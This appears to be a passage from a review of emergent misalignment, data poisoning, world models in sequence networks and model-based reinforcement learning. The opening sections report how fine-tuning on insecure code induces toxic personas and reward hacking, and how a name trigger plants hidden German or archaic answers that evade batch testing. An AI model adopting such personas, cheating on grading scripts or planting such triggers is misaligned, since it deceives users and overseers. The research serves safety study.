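The leading account is that the model infers what sort of author would produce the data. Pretraining exposes a model to many kinds of writers and characters, and later training makes it answer as one of them, a helpful assistant. New data that such an assistant would rarely write then raise the probability of other characters. A made-up example with Bayes' rule shows how fast this could happen. Suppose a careful assistant writes insecure code in 2 per cent of replies, a careless one in 50 per cent and a malicious one in 90 per cent, and their prior probabilities are 98.9, 1 and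 0.1 per cent. After five insecure replies in a row, the malicious assistant has a probability of 65 per cent and the careless one nearly all the rest. After ten, the malicious assistant has a probability of 97 per cent. But a careful assistant would also write insecure code for a teacher who asked for it, so the same replies to that request would hardly change the probabilities.

The data are equally consistent with an author who is malicious only when programming. The account has to assume that such an author has a low prior probability, perhaps because few real writers are like that.

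Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for these characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations using a few features from a large set, in this case 2.1 million. They ranked the features by how much their activity rose after training on bad advice, then tested the top 1,000 by steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction in the activations. Ten features controlled the misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they call the toxic persona, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and several others respond to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the misaligned models.

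Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models and reached misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent by steering a single feature. They also found that relevant subject matter was not enough to cause the effect, and that the structure of the responses, or phrasing typical of language models, was important. Wang and colleagues found that human-written answers caused broad misalignment only if the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Most of the evidence concerns data generated by language models, so it may exaggerate how easily ordinary human errors would cause broad misalignment.

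An experiment with reinforcement learning also supports the idea that the characters already exist in the model. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for giving wrong advice, and it became misaligned even though the rewards contained no malicious text to copy. In its written reasoning, it sometimes called itself a "bad boy" or another character instead of ChatGPT.

If misalignment depends on inferring an author, models that learned more about authors should show it more. Betley and colleagues report that misalignment was nearly absent in weaker recent models, but occurred in about 20 per cent of answers from GPT-4o and about 50 per cent from the newer GPT-4.1. These models differ in much more than what they learned about authors, so the trend with ability doesn't isolate a better model of the data's source as the cause. The results also depend on the test, because asking for answers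 as program code brought out misalignment in models that had shown none before. Wang and colleagues mention experiments in which misalignment appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters, and models with 14 billion gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time.

Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and retrained it on either secure code or good health advice, with four examples per step. After only 35 steps, the rate of misaligned answers was 0.1 per cent with secure code and 0.5 per cent with health advice. This suggests that the model still had its helpful character and that a little evidence was enough to bring it back. On a wider set of tests, however, some bad behaviour remained after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

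### Characters that blur

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that bad data also damage a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They trained four models on insecure code and copies of the same four on secure code. They then asked each model to play 100 characters, such as a tour guide in the Himalayas, and to rate 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times each.

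The insecure models gave more extreme answers. In GPT-4o, the share of ratings at 0 or 5 rose from 19 per cent to 73 per cent, compared with 48 per cent after training on secure code. The models also answered the same question less consistently when playing the same character. Consistency, measured as the inverse of the average spread across repetitions, fell by 75 per cent on average. It fell by 60 per cent after training on secure code, so most of the loss came from fine-tuning in general. A test of general knowledge showed no detectable loss in any of the four models, and GPT-4o still looked up numbers in a table without error, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain these changes.

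Two results are hard to explain as a simple switch to a dark character. When given no role, most of the insecure models rated every moral concern highly, including care and fairness, whereas the original models rated care and fairness low when told to play a toxic character. In one of the models, Qwen3-235B, the activations for 1,000 characters also varied along fewer directions than before. Costa and Vicente measured this with the participation ratio, which counts roughly how many directions carry the variation. Moving every character equally far towards a dark one would leave the ratio unchanged, but in the last layer it was 10.5 per cent below the original model's. This drop was about 7 percentage points larger than the one after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, though, the difference between insecure and secure code was only half a percentage point, and each condition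 had a single training run.

One measurement fits poorly with the idea of collapse. In the insecure models, the average ratings of different characters moved 70 per cent further apart on the usual measure because extreme answers stretch the differences, so the characters became cruder but not more alike. The quick recovery is also easier to explain if the characters survive, since a hundred or so examples of secure code seem too few to rebuild lost distinctions, though nobody has repeated the questionnaires on a recovered model. Costa and Vicente accept that the collapse and the switch can happen together. To test whether the switch can occur alone, they propose training that preserves the original answers in character.

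### Giving the bad data a harmless reason

Training on insecure code did no broad damage when a teacher had asked for the code. Inoculation prompting applies this finding by adding an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, then removing it afterwards. Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that a single added instruction effectively limited the side effects of training data. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), other researchers reported in 2025 that the method cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in a company's real reinforcement learning, where models had learned to cheat for rewards.

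*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) gives a simple model of why instructing a language model to misbehave during training can reduce its misbehaviour afterwards. Training changes a trait while the instruction is present, and a fraction k of that change carries over to prompts without it. Suppose every training example cheats, and before training the language model cheats 90 per cent of the time when told to and 5 per cent of the time otherwise. Training with the instruction can then raise its cheating rate by only 10 points, while training without it can raise the rate by 95. Even if k is 1, the language model trained with the instruction ends up cheating about 15 per cent of the time on ordinary prompts, instead of 100. This explanation predicts that instructions which bring out more bad behaviour before training leave less of it afterwards, and Wichers and colleagues found that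 they do.

Inoculation may work by reducing what is left to learn, or by changing what the model infers about the author. Both explanations could hold at once, because an instruction to cheat also gives an honest author a reason to cheat. They differ in what they imply about larger models. Under the first, inoculation requires only that the model follow the instruction, while under the second it should depend on how much the model knows about authors. No experiment has separated the two explanations.

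A model can still produce the unwanted behaviour after inoculation. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) recommends leaving the instruction off a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. This reduced leakage of the unwanted behaviour into ordinary prompts and preserved more of the wanted behaviour, but the model still showed the unwanted behaviour when explicitly asked for it. *Inoculation Adapters* replaces the instruction with adapters, which are temporary changes to the weights that bring out the unwanted trait during training. The basic version suppressed the trait strongly but lost more of the wanted behaviour than prompting did.

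### Clean data that strengthen the poison

Adding good examples to training data can strengthen the effect of bad ones, although it normally weakens it or makes no difference. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *Homeopathic Learning*. They instructed Qwen3-8B always to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, the trained copy answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time and everyone else in English. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German.

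The proportion of poisoned lists also mattered. With 30,000 lists in total, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7 per cent when 30 per cent of the lists were poisoned, and was zero when all were. In another experiment, the bad examples used bird names that had gone out of use since 1838, which can lead a model to answer like someone from the nineteenth century. Six hundred of these examples had little effect alone, but with 20,000 clean examples the rate of old-fashioned answers to Michael rose to 71.9 per cent.

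Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression on two features, the task of continuing lists and the name Michael. In the poisoned data the two always occur together, so nothing shows which one goes with German. Training favours small changes to the weights, and the task is the more prominent feature, so the model ties German to lists. Ordinary conversation contains no lists, and the German never shows. Clean lists without German rule out the task as the cause and leave only the name. If n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, the share of the trait that appears in conversation with Michael is

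L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to tie the trait to the task and to the name, respectively, and c is much larger than a. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3 per cent for 5,000 poisoned lists alone and 76 per cent when 100,000 matching clean lists are added. If the clean data are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3 per cent.

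The experiments mostly support this. When general instructions replaced the clean lists, the model produced no German, and removing the names from all the lists eliminated the effect. But the formula can't explain why Gemma, a second model, learned German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean ones, or why the effect disappeared with a simpler training algorithm.

Clarke and colleagues got the same result with a small network that classifies handwritten digits, so the effect does not require a model of authors. They put a white patch on some images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. After training on 500 of these, the network classified 9.8 per cent of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5 per cent.

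Inoculation has the same weakness, because its instruction appears only beside bad examples. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating under an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. Training raised the model's rate of misaligned answers under that instruction from 4.3 to 6.7 per cent. When 80 per cent of the training examples were instead clean answers under an ordinary prompt, the rate under the instruction was 15.7 per cent, while the rate under the ordinary prompt stayed near its original level. The instruction gave the model a harmless reason to cheat, which kept the bad behaviour out of ordinary use, but the contrast with clean data tied that behaviour more firmly to the instruction.

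Information about where data come from can therefore help or do harm. The unreliable tags and the teacher's request both limited the wrong conclusions models drew from bad data, but here a name that marks the bad source triggers a hidden behaviour. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing marks that identify a source before mixing data from several models, but they haven't tested this. It would also remove the clues from which a model could learn to trust one source less than another. They warn that testing a suspicious batch on its own is not enough, since the 5,000 lists for Michael would have passed.

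## Internal maps in sequence models and their failures off the training distribution

Few of the experiments on wrong labels, rewards and documents measured whether the models had a world model. This is easier to check in board games, street grids and block puzzles, because a short program can compute the true state after every move. Researchers can then compare the state a network represents with what it does in situations unlike its training data. The training data contain no errors, so recovery means still making legal moves, or still reaching the goal, after a distribution shift.

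### Othello

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, built OthelloGPT to test whether a network that predicts sequences memorises them or represents what produces them. They gave it no rules and no information about which squares are adjacent. After it was trained on the moves of random legal games, its top prediction for the next move in new games was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers removed every game that opened on C5, a quarter of all possible games, from the training data.

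They also edited the board in the network's activations. To turn a white disc on E6 black, for example, they adjusted the activations until a probe classified that square as black, and repeated this at each later layer. The network's predictions then changed to match the edited board, so it was using its representation of the board to choose moves.

Later studies found that many other networks also encode the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello, and all of them learned the board layout. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), even a one-layer transformer encodes the board, though deeper ones encode it more strongly.

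*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), the student work that Mitchell describes, reported that the network works out the board by adding up many narrow rules. It seems to choose legal moves in much the same way. A move in Othello is legal if a straight line of the opponent's discs connects the chosen square to one of the player's own. There are 1,036 such patterns, and neurons in layers 4 to 6, alone or in small groups, detected about three-quarters of them almost without error. Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played, which helps predict legal moves because nobody can reach a corner in the first few moves.

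An ordinary program would update the board one move at a time, in up to 60 steps, but OthelloGPT has only eight layers and must do much of the work in parallel. Readers of the students' report pointed out that any method for checking legal moves looks like many local checks when run in parallel. The students could not rule out that the network also contains one compact algorithm. They suspected that its rare illegal moves come from unusual positions that its learned rules cover badly, since a simple Othello program makes no illegal moves.

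*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found a similar mechanism in language models that do arithmetic. Many neurons in these models follow simple rules about numbers. One responds when the result is between 4 and 6 and raises the score of the answer 5. The model gives the answer with the highest combined score from many such rules, and no part of it adds digit by digit as people do on paper. By contrast, the wave solution that small networks learned for modular addition works for every pair of numbers. Rules tied to particular numbers give less reason to expect correct answers outside the range the model was trained on.

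More recent work suggests that the form of a world model depends on the task. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) found that a transformer trained on Sudoku organises its activations by the groups of cells the rules apply to, such as rows and columns, instead of by individual cells. In *MetaOthello* (2026), single networks learned several variants of Othello with conflicting rules. Each network used the same representation for all variants where the rules agreed and different ones only where the rules conflicted. When the variants differed sharply, the network settled on one of them early.

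### A taxi network with an incoherent map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a real counterpart to the taxi example. They trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A training ride consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of turns, each in one of eight compass directions. One network learned from 2.9 million shortest paths between the endpoints of real taxi rides. Another learned from 31 million shortest paths on maps where some streets were randomly lengthened to represent traffic, and a third from 91 million random walks through the city.

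All three networks seemed to have learned the street map. Their top predicted next turn was legal nearly 100 per cent of the time, and 96 to 99 per cent of their complete routes between new pairs of places were valid. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97 per cent of new pairs.

But legal turns are weak evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each holding up to 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random keeps no record of the board, yet its choice is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns fill up only near the end of the game.

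They therefore tested whether each network accepted the same longer continuations after two routes that reached the same intersection and had the same destination. The network trained on shortest paths did so for only 10 per cent of places, the one trained on shortest paths with traffic for 5 per cent, and the one trained on random walks for 50 per cent. Language models of the time had similar trouble with seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fully determined the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it usually accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other.

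Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. They generated routes for 6,400 pairs of places and added a street wherever a route needed one that did not exist. The map included streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and others that would have had to pass above neighbouring streets. For comparison, they inserted random mistakes into correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one, so random mistakes alone do not explain the network's errors.

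Finally, they forced the cab off its route. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with either a random legal turn or the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability. They always left some way to reach the destination. The table gives the percentage of valid routes.

| Training rides | Replacement turn | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
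|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest paths | Least likely | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | Random | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | Least likely | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | Random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Random walks | Least likely | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

A typical shortest path in these data has about 39 turns, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of rides include at least one. The network trained on shortest paths failed on about the same share of rides, so a single detour was evidently enough to ruin most routes. The network trained on random walks handled far more detours but still failed about half the time in the harshest test.

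### The map inside the network

Beckmann and colleagues then examined the activations of the network trained on random walks, whose reconstructed map had looked incoherent. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections, which gave each intersection its own direction. On new rides, they estimated the cab's position as the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, this estimate was right at least 90 per cent of the time.

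The network also encodes the streets. For each compass direction, Beckmann and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict which intersection a turn in that direction would reach. At intersections not used in training, the probes were correct in 89.2 per cent of cases, compared with 0.03 per cent with shuffled answers.

To test whether the network uses this map, they changed the cab's position on it. They picked two intersections that were each one turn from the destination but required different turns. When a ride reached the first, they subtracted the direction representing that intersection from the network's activations and added the direction representing the second. The network then chose the turn that would reach the destination from the second intersection in 93 per cent of 200 cases. It never chose that turn without the edit, and did so in only 8 per cent of cases when they substituted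 the directions of random intersections.

Reaching a destination depends on another mechanism, a "goal compass" that encodes the direction from the current intersection to the destination. Removing it hardly affected whether turns were legal, but the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94 to 23 per cent.

The network works out its position mainly from the positions it has encoded for recent moves, rather than from the whole list of turns each time. On rides of about 30 moves, erasing those encoded positions cut the share of correctly identified intersections from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent. When the last six were kept, the share was 91.7 per cent.

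### How a faithful map leads to illegal turns

The illegal turns start with how the network stores its map. It uses a separate direction for each of about 4,500 intersections, but 90 per cent of the variation in these directions lies in 244 dimensions. That is too few dimensions for all the directions to be at right angles, so they overlap. On average, an intersection's direction is 48 degrees from the most similar one. Any signal for one intersection is therefore also a weaker signal for others. Researchers call this superposition.

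If the signal for the cab's true position has strength s, the most similar intersection scores s × cos 48°, or about 0.67s, before noise. It overtakes the true one if noise adds over 0.33s more to its score than to the true one's. This takes a noise difference of 165 at a signal of 500, about the level to which Beckmann and colleagues restored weak signals in their experiments, and 56 at a signal of 170.

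Long rides to distant places weaken the signal and add noise. Training rides started a median of nine moves from their destination, but the pairs of places that Vafa and colleagues used to draw the map were a median of 32 moves apart. Beckmann and colleagues found that positions where the cab had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go made up 0.1 per cent of positions in ordinary rides and 5.4 per cent in the test, but 57 per cent of the illegal turns happened there. The signal dropped sharply in these positions, while noise grew with the number of moves. The signal is also weaker on improbable routes and at intersections whose directions overlap with many others.

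The network often represents a wrong intersection more strongly than the true one without making an illegal turn. It represents intersections with the same legal turns by similar directions in its activations, so the wrong intersection usually permits the same next turn. The network can then use its record of recent positions to correct the error. When the signal is weaker, the network also confuses the true position with less similar intersections. In a quarter of the illegal turns, the wrong intersection that became strongest shared only about a third of its legal turns with the true one. In another 29 per cent, the signal was so weak that the strongest rival had almost nothing in common with the true position. In 24 per cent, the true intersection was still the strongest, but other active intersections added enough weight to an illegal turn. Another 16 per cent occurred late in rides with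 the destination still far off, when a feature that promotes stopping was active and noise was unusually high.

Beckmann and colleagues confirmed this explanation by intervening on the activations. Weakening the signal and adding noise on rides that were going well produced illegal turns. Restoring the signal where it had nearly vanished cut the probability of an illegal turn by 75 per cent. Removing the noise where the true intersection still had the strongest signal cut it by 90 per cent.

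They then strengthened the correct position after every move for whole rides. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. In the harshest detour test, the share that reached the destination rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. (Vafa and colleagues had reported 51 per cent on that test, but with a standard error of five points.) This repair is evidence about the cause, but it can't serve as a remedy in a working system because someone has to follow the cab on the real map and tell the network where it is.

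A single forced turn did not disrupt the network's internal representation of position more than a turn the network selected itself. But the least likely turn usually leads away from the destination, so repeated detours produced long, improbable rides far from the destination, where the position signal is weakest.

The same weakness explains the low score on pairs of routes that end at the same intersection. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 such pairs. The network had encoded the right intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The errors came later, in the long continuations. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the share of pairs that passed fell from 98 to 17 per cent.

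### What the training rides teach

Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to the networks trained on shortest paths and to two smaller networks that other researchers had trained on random walks. One of the smaller networks also learned to predict its own next internal state. The table gives the results as percentages. The second column shows the share of intersections that the researchers could identify at least 90 per cent of the time, and the third shows the accuracy of the probes for streets. The last column shows the results of the test that replaced 75 per cent of turns with the least likely legal one.

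| Network | Intersections readable | Streets readable | Rides between distant places without an illegal turn | Arrivals despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7 | 23.5 | 71.7 | 0.0 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 17.1 | 12.2 | 74.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walks, large | 99.6 | 89.2 | 91.5 | 63.1 |
| Random walks, small | 99.7 | 81.9 | 96.7 | 77.5 |
| Random walks, small, also predicts next state | 99.9 | 94.8 | 97.3 | 78.5 |

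The likely reason is that random walks train a network to know every legal turn. On a shortest path there is usually one correct turn, and a network can often predict it from the direction of the destination, without knowing exactly where the cab is. Both networks trained on shortest paths had a goal compass. On a random walk every legal turn is equally likely, so the network can predict well only if it knows all of them, and they depend on the exact intersection.

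Another explanation is that the random-walk training data includes many turns away from the destination, while the shortest-path data includes none. The same detour is therefore a much larger distribution shift for the network trained on shortest paths, and the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the better map.

Network size and amount of training don't explain the gap. The network trained on shortest paths was much smaller than the large one trained on random walks and had far less training data. But the network trained on shortest paths with traffic also learned a poor map, even though it had the same 1.5 billion parameters as the large random-walk network and processed more tokens in training (8.4 billion against 4.7 billion, counting repeats). However, its training data contained only a third as many different rides.

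Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in two versions of OthelloGPT, one trained on games from human championships and the other on random legal games. Both played complete legal games when no moves were replaced. When the researchers replaced 10 per cent of moves with random legal ones, the championship-trained network completed 5 per cent of games legally, and the network trained on random games completed 97 per cent. Here too the random training set was far larger, with 20 million games compared with about 140,000.

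Among the networks trained on random walks, the smaller ones encoded the intersections about as well as the large one but navigated better. They lost track of the cab on 0.2 to 0.6 per cent of moves, compared with 1.5 per cent for the large one. They had also trained on the same data six times, and the large one only once, so either their size or the longer training could explain the difference.

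The right way to read a map from a network is also less clear than these percentages suggest. In a separate test of the network trained on shortest paths, a trained linear probe identified the intersection in 92 per cent of cases, and the method based on averages did so in 54 per cent. But moving the cab's represented position along the probe's directions worked in only 20.5 per cent of cases, compared with 35.5 per cent for the averages. The network evidently does not always use the directions that best reveal a position.

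### Planetary orbits

In their later study, Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict orbits, using 10 million simulated solar systems, each a list of positions at regular intervals. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet doesn't move.

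After further training on examples of gravitational forces, however, the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. To find out which law the network's predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. In one, the force is proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and does not depend on distance at all. For comparison, they predicted each force from the two most similar examples, judged by the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from these predictions in all five samples.

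This comparison favours the method that receives the true masses. The force depends on the planets' masses, but the simulated planets are so light that their masses hardly affect their orbits, so the network could not infer the masses from the positions alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by including two force values from every test orbit in the training data. Two other results address the objection more fully. When they rescaled the forces within each orbit so that the masses no longer mattered, the network's predictions for our own solar system were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, which can be inferred from the bodies' motions. Its predictions followed a force proportional to m₁/eʳ, which weakens with distance but is not Newton's law.

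Predicting a planet's next position does not require knowing the force. Kepler predicted orbits accurately by describing them as ellipses, before Newton explained them. The network may have found regularities like Kepler's, or several that each work for some orbits. Three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also mostly did badly when given an orbit with ten force values and asked to fill in the rest. They had presumably learned Newton's law from their training text, but the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces.

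Training on sequences taught some networks things they could reuse on other tasks. A transformer trained to predict Othello moves then learned to judge which player had more discs with 95.6 per cent accuracy, while one that started from scratch reached 75.4 per cent. The researchers also trained another kind of network to output the whole board, and it often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

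### Larger problems in Blocksworld

Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, asked whether models that recover more of the world model cope better with distribution shift. Blocksworld is a puzzle in which an arm moves one block at a time to build a given stack. Each action is legal only under certain conditions. For example, the arm can pick up a block only if the arm is empty and no other block lies on top of that block.

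The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters, on plans for three to five blocks. One group of models learned from near-optimal plans from a standard planning program. A second group learned from random walks, which are short sequences of random legal actions whose final state serves as the goal. A third group learned from random walks that never returned to an earlier state. The researchers used the same number of plans for every model and trained each version three times.

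Emami and colleagues measured how well the models recovered the world in two ways. First, they trained linear probes on the activations to predict whether a proposed action was legal, and the probes were almost perfect for all the models. Second, they measured how often, at a random point in a plan, a model's output probabilities ranked every legal next action above every illegal one. The models differed greatly on this second measure. They then tested the models on problems with six to ten blocks. The table gives average percentages.

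| Training plans | All legal actions rated above illegal ones, 3–5 blocks | Goals reached, 3–5 blocks | 6 blocks | 7 blocks | 8 blocks | 9 blocks | 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80 | 97 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks without repeated states | 36 | 99 | 53 | 28 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Near-optimal plans | 9 | 100 | 59 | 31 | 14 | 6 | 6 |

The models that best separated legal from illegal actions on small problems reached no goals on larger ones. Models trained on near-optimal plans separated them worst but reached the most goals. Their results varied so much between runs, however, that their lead over models trained on random walks without repeated states means little. The probes for legal actions remained accurate on the larger problems for every model, including those that reached no goals.

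On the larger problems, 51 to 72 per cent of the plans from models trained on ordinary random walks contained only legal actions, a higher share than for the other models. The random-walk models moved blocks correctly without building the right stack, much as the taxi network kept to the streets after it lost its goal compass. Their training may explain this, because short random walks that often double back rarely end far from where they started, and larger problems need longer plans. In the taxi experiments, by contrast, random walks had up to 100 moves, and the detours kept the cab in the same city.

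The probes may also have measured the wrong part of the world model. In the models trained on random walks, the probes could decode whether the arm was empty, but they did poorly on which block lay on which, the information that defines a goal. Emami and colleagues did not edit the activations, so they couldn't tell whether the models used the information the probes found. The theorems about world models allow for a network that contains an accurate model but doesn't use it to plan.

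The measure based on output probabilities scores a model higher for giving substantial probability to every legal action, including those that lead away from the goal. But a model trained on near-optimal plans can reasonably give such actions low probability, and one trained on walks without repeated states had no examples of actions that undid the previous one. Their low scores may therefore reflect what they learned about good plans more than a failure to learn the rules.

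## How planning agents relearn after their environment changes

The taxi and Blocksworld networks did not keep learning when researchers changed their conditions. An agent that does keep learning can correct its world model after a change, and might then need much less new experience to recover than an agent without a world model. Recovery here means getting back to nearly the best possible performance. Researchers measure either whether an agent recovers or how much training it needs.

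### One changed reward in a corridor

In reinforcement learning, a model-free agent learns how much reward to expect from each action, but not what the action leads to. One such method, Q-learning, stores a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. If the action brings a reward r and leads to state s′, the agent moves the stored value towards

r + γ × (the highest stored value in s′),

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A model-based agent instead learns an explicit world model, which gives the reward and the next state for each action. It can then calculate the value V of every state without moving, by repeating

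V(s) = the highest value of r + γV(s′) over all actions

for all states until the numbers stop changing. This is value iteration.

Suppose a corridor has five squares, numbered from left to right, with a goal worth 4 to the left of square 1 and a goal worth 2 to the right of square 5. An agent in square 1 can only move left. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, each extra move before reaching a goal lowers that goal's value by 10 per cent.

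| Starting square | Left goal, worth 4 | Right goal, worth 2 | Left goal, worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | out of reach | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.60 | 1.46 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 2.92 | 1.80 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 2.62 | 2.00 | 0.66 |

At first, going left is best everywhere. If the left goal's reward drops to 1, going right becomes best on squares 2 to 5, although only one reward has changed. An agent with a correct model needs to see the new reward only once. It then updates that reward in its model, reruns value iteration, and reaches the right goal in three moves on its next trip from square 3.

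A Q-learning agent that also trusts each new observation fully changes only the value of its last move, from 4 to 1. On the second trip it still goes left, because the stored value of going left from square 2 is 3.6. Arriving on square 1 corrects that to 0.9. On the third trip it turns round at square 2, where going right has a stored value of 2.92, but that value is based on turning back at square 3 and collecting the old reward of 4. The agent therefore goes back and forth while the outdated values shrink by 10 per cent at a time. If it goes left whenever two values are equal, it needs 27 moves to reach the goal on the right. In a larger maze, it would have to correct the values along every path that used to lead to the left goal.

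### The LoCA test

In *The LoCA Regret*, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) turned this contrast into a test called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). The environment has two goals, T1 and T2, far apart, and a zone around T1 that an agent can't leave once it has entered. The test has three phases:

1. T1 is worth 4 and T2 is worth 2. The agent trains everywhere until it stops improving.
2. T1 drops to 1. The agent trains only inside the zone around T1, so it sees the new reward but nothing else.
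3. The agent trains everywhere again. At regular intervals, the researchers pause training and start the agent about halfway between the goals to see whether it goes to T2.

If fᵢ is the share of attempts in test i that reach T2 in time, and Δ is the number of training steps between tests, then

LoCA regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) × Δ.

If an agent is tested every 1,000 steps and succeeds in 0, 40 and 80 per cent of attempts in the first three tests, then 100 per cent in every later test, its regret is 1,800 steps. An ideal model-based agent has zero regret because it has already worked out the new route in the second phase.

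Van Seijen and colleagues first tried the test on simple methods in a 25-by-4 grid. The table gives regret, in thousands of steps, for agents that learned the new task from scratch and agents that went through all three phases.

| Method | From scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model with value iteration | 7.3 | 0 |
| The same, with five times as many states to learn | 33.0 | 0 |
| Learned model, but updating only the value of the current state | 10.3 | 1.7 |
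| Sarsa(λ), a model-free method that passes rewards back along recent moves | 30.1 | 14.9 |
| Q-learning | 68.3 | 39.5 |

The second agent had to learn about a random feature that was irrelevant to the task, which made it slightly slower than Sarsa(λ) when learning from scratch. Comparing only that speed would not have shown the advantage of its model.

They then tested MuZero, a DeepMind program that had achieved the best results on Atari video games by planning with a learned model. The task was Mountain Car, in which a cart with a weak engine has to get up a hill, with a second goal added at the bottom. With its best settings, MuZero had a LoCA regret of 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), a simple model-free method. Other settings that learned the task gave regrets between 2,460 and 6,120. Even MuZero's best result was well short of the ideal on an easy problem.

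### Why planning agents adapted poorly

Two years later, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) argued in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* against using the third phase to measure adaptivity. Once an agent can train everywhere again, almost any method will eventually adapt, and its speed also depends on how well it explores. They instead evaluated agents in the second phase, from starting points all over the environment. They count an agent as adaptive if it performs close to optimally in both of the first two phases.

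In the corridor, this means that the agent always trains from square 1. Q-learning would lower the value of one move and leave the values at squares 2 to 5 unchanged, however long the training lasted. An agent can pass the test only if it applies what it learned about the change to squares it hasn't revisited.

Wan and colleagues ran this test on PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn a world model from camera images. PlaNet chooses each action by running candidates through the model, while DreamerV2 trains a policy on experience generated by the model. The task was to hold the tip of a two-jointed arm on one of two targets. Both agents learned the original task, but neither adapted when the reward for one target dropped.

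Experiments with simpler agents pointed to faults in planning. One is that an agent may update only the value of its current state, so information about the change never spreads beyond the zone around T1. Wan and colleagues suspect that MuZero has a similar weakness, because it updates values only for states it has visited.

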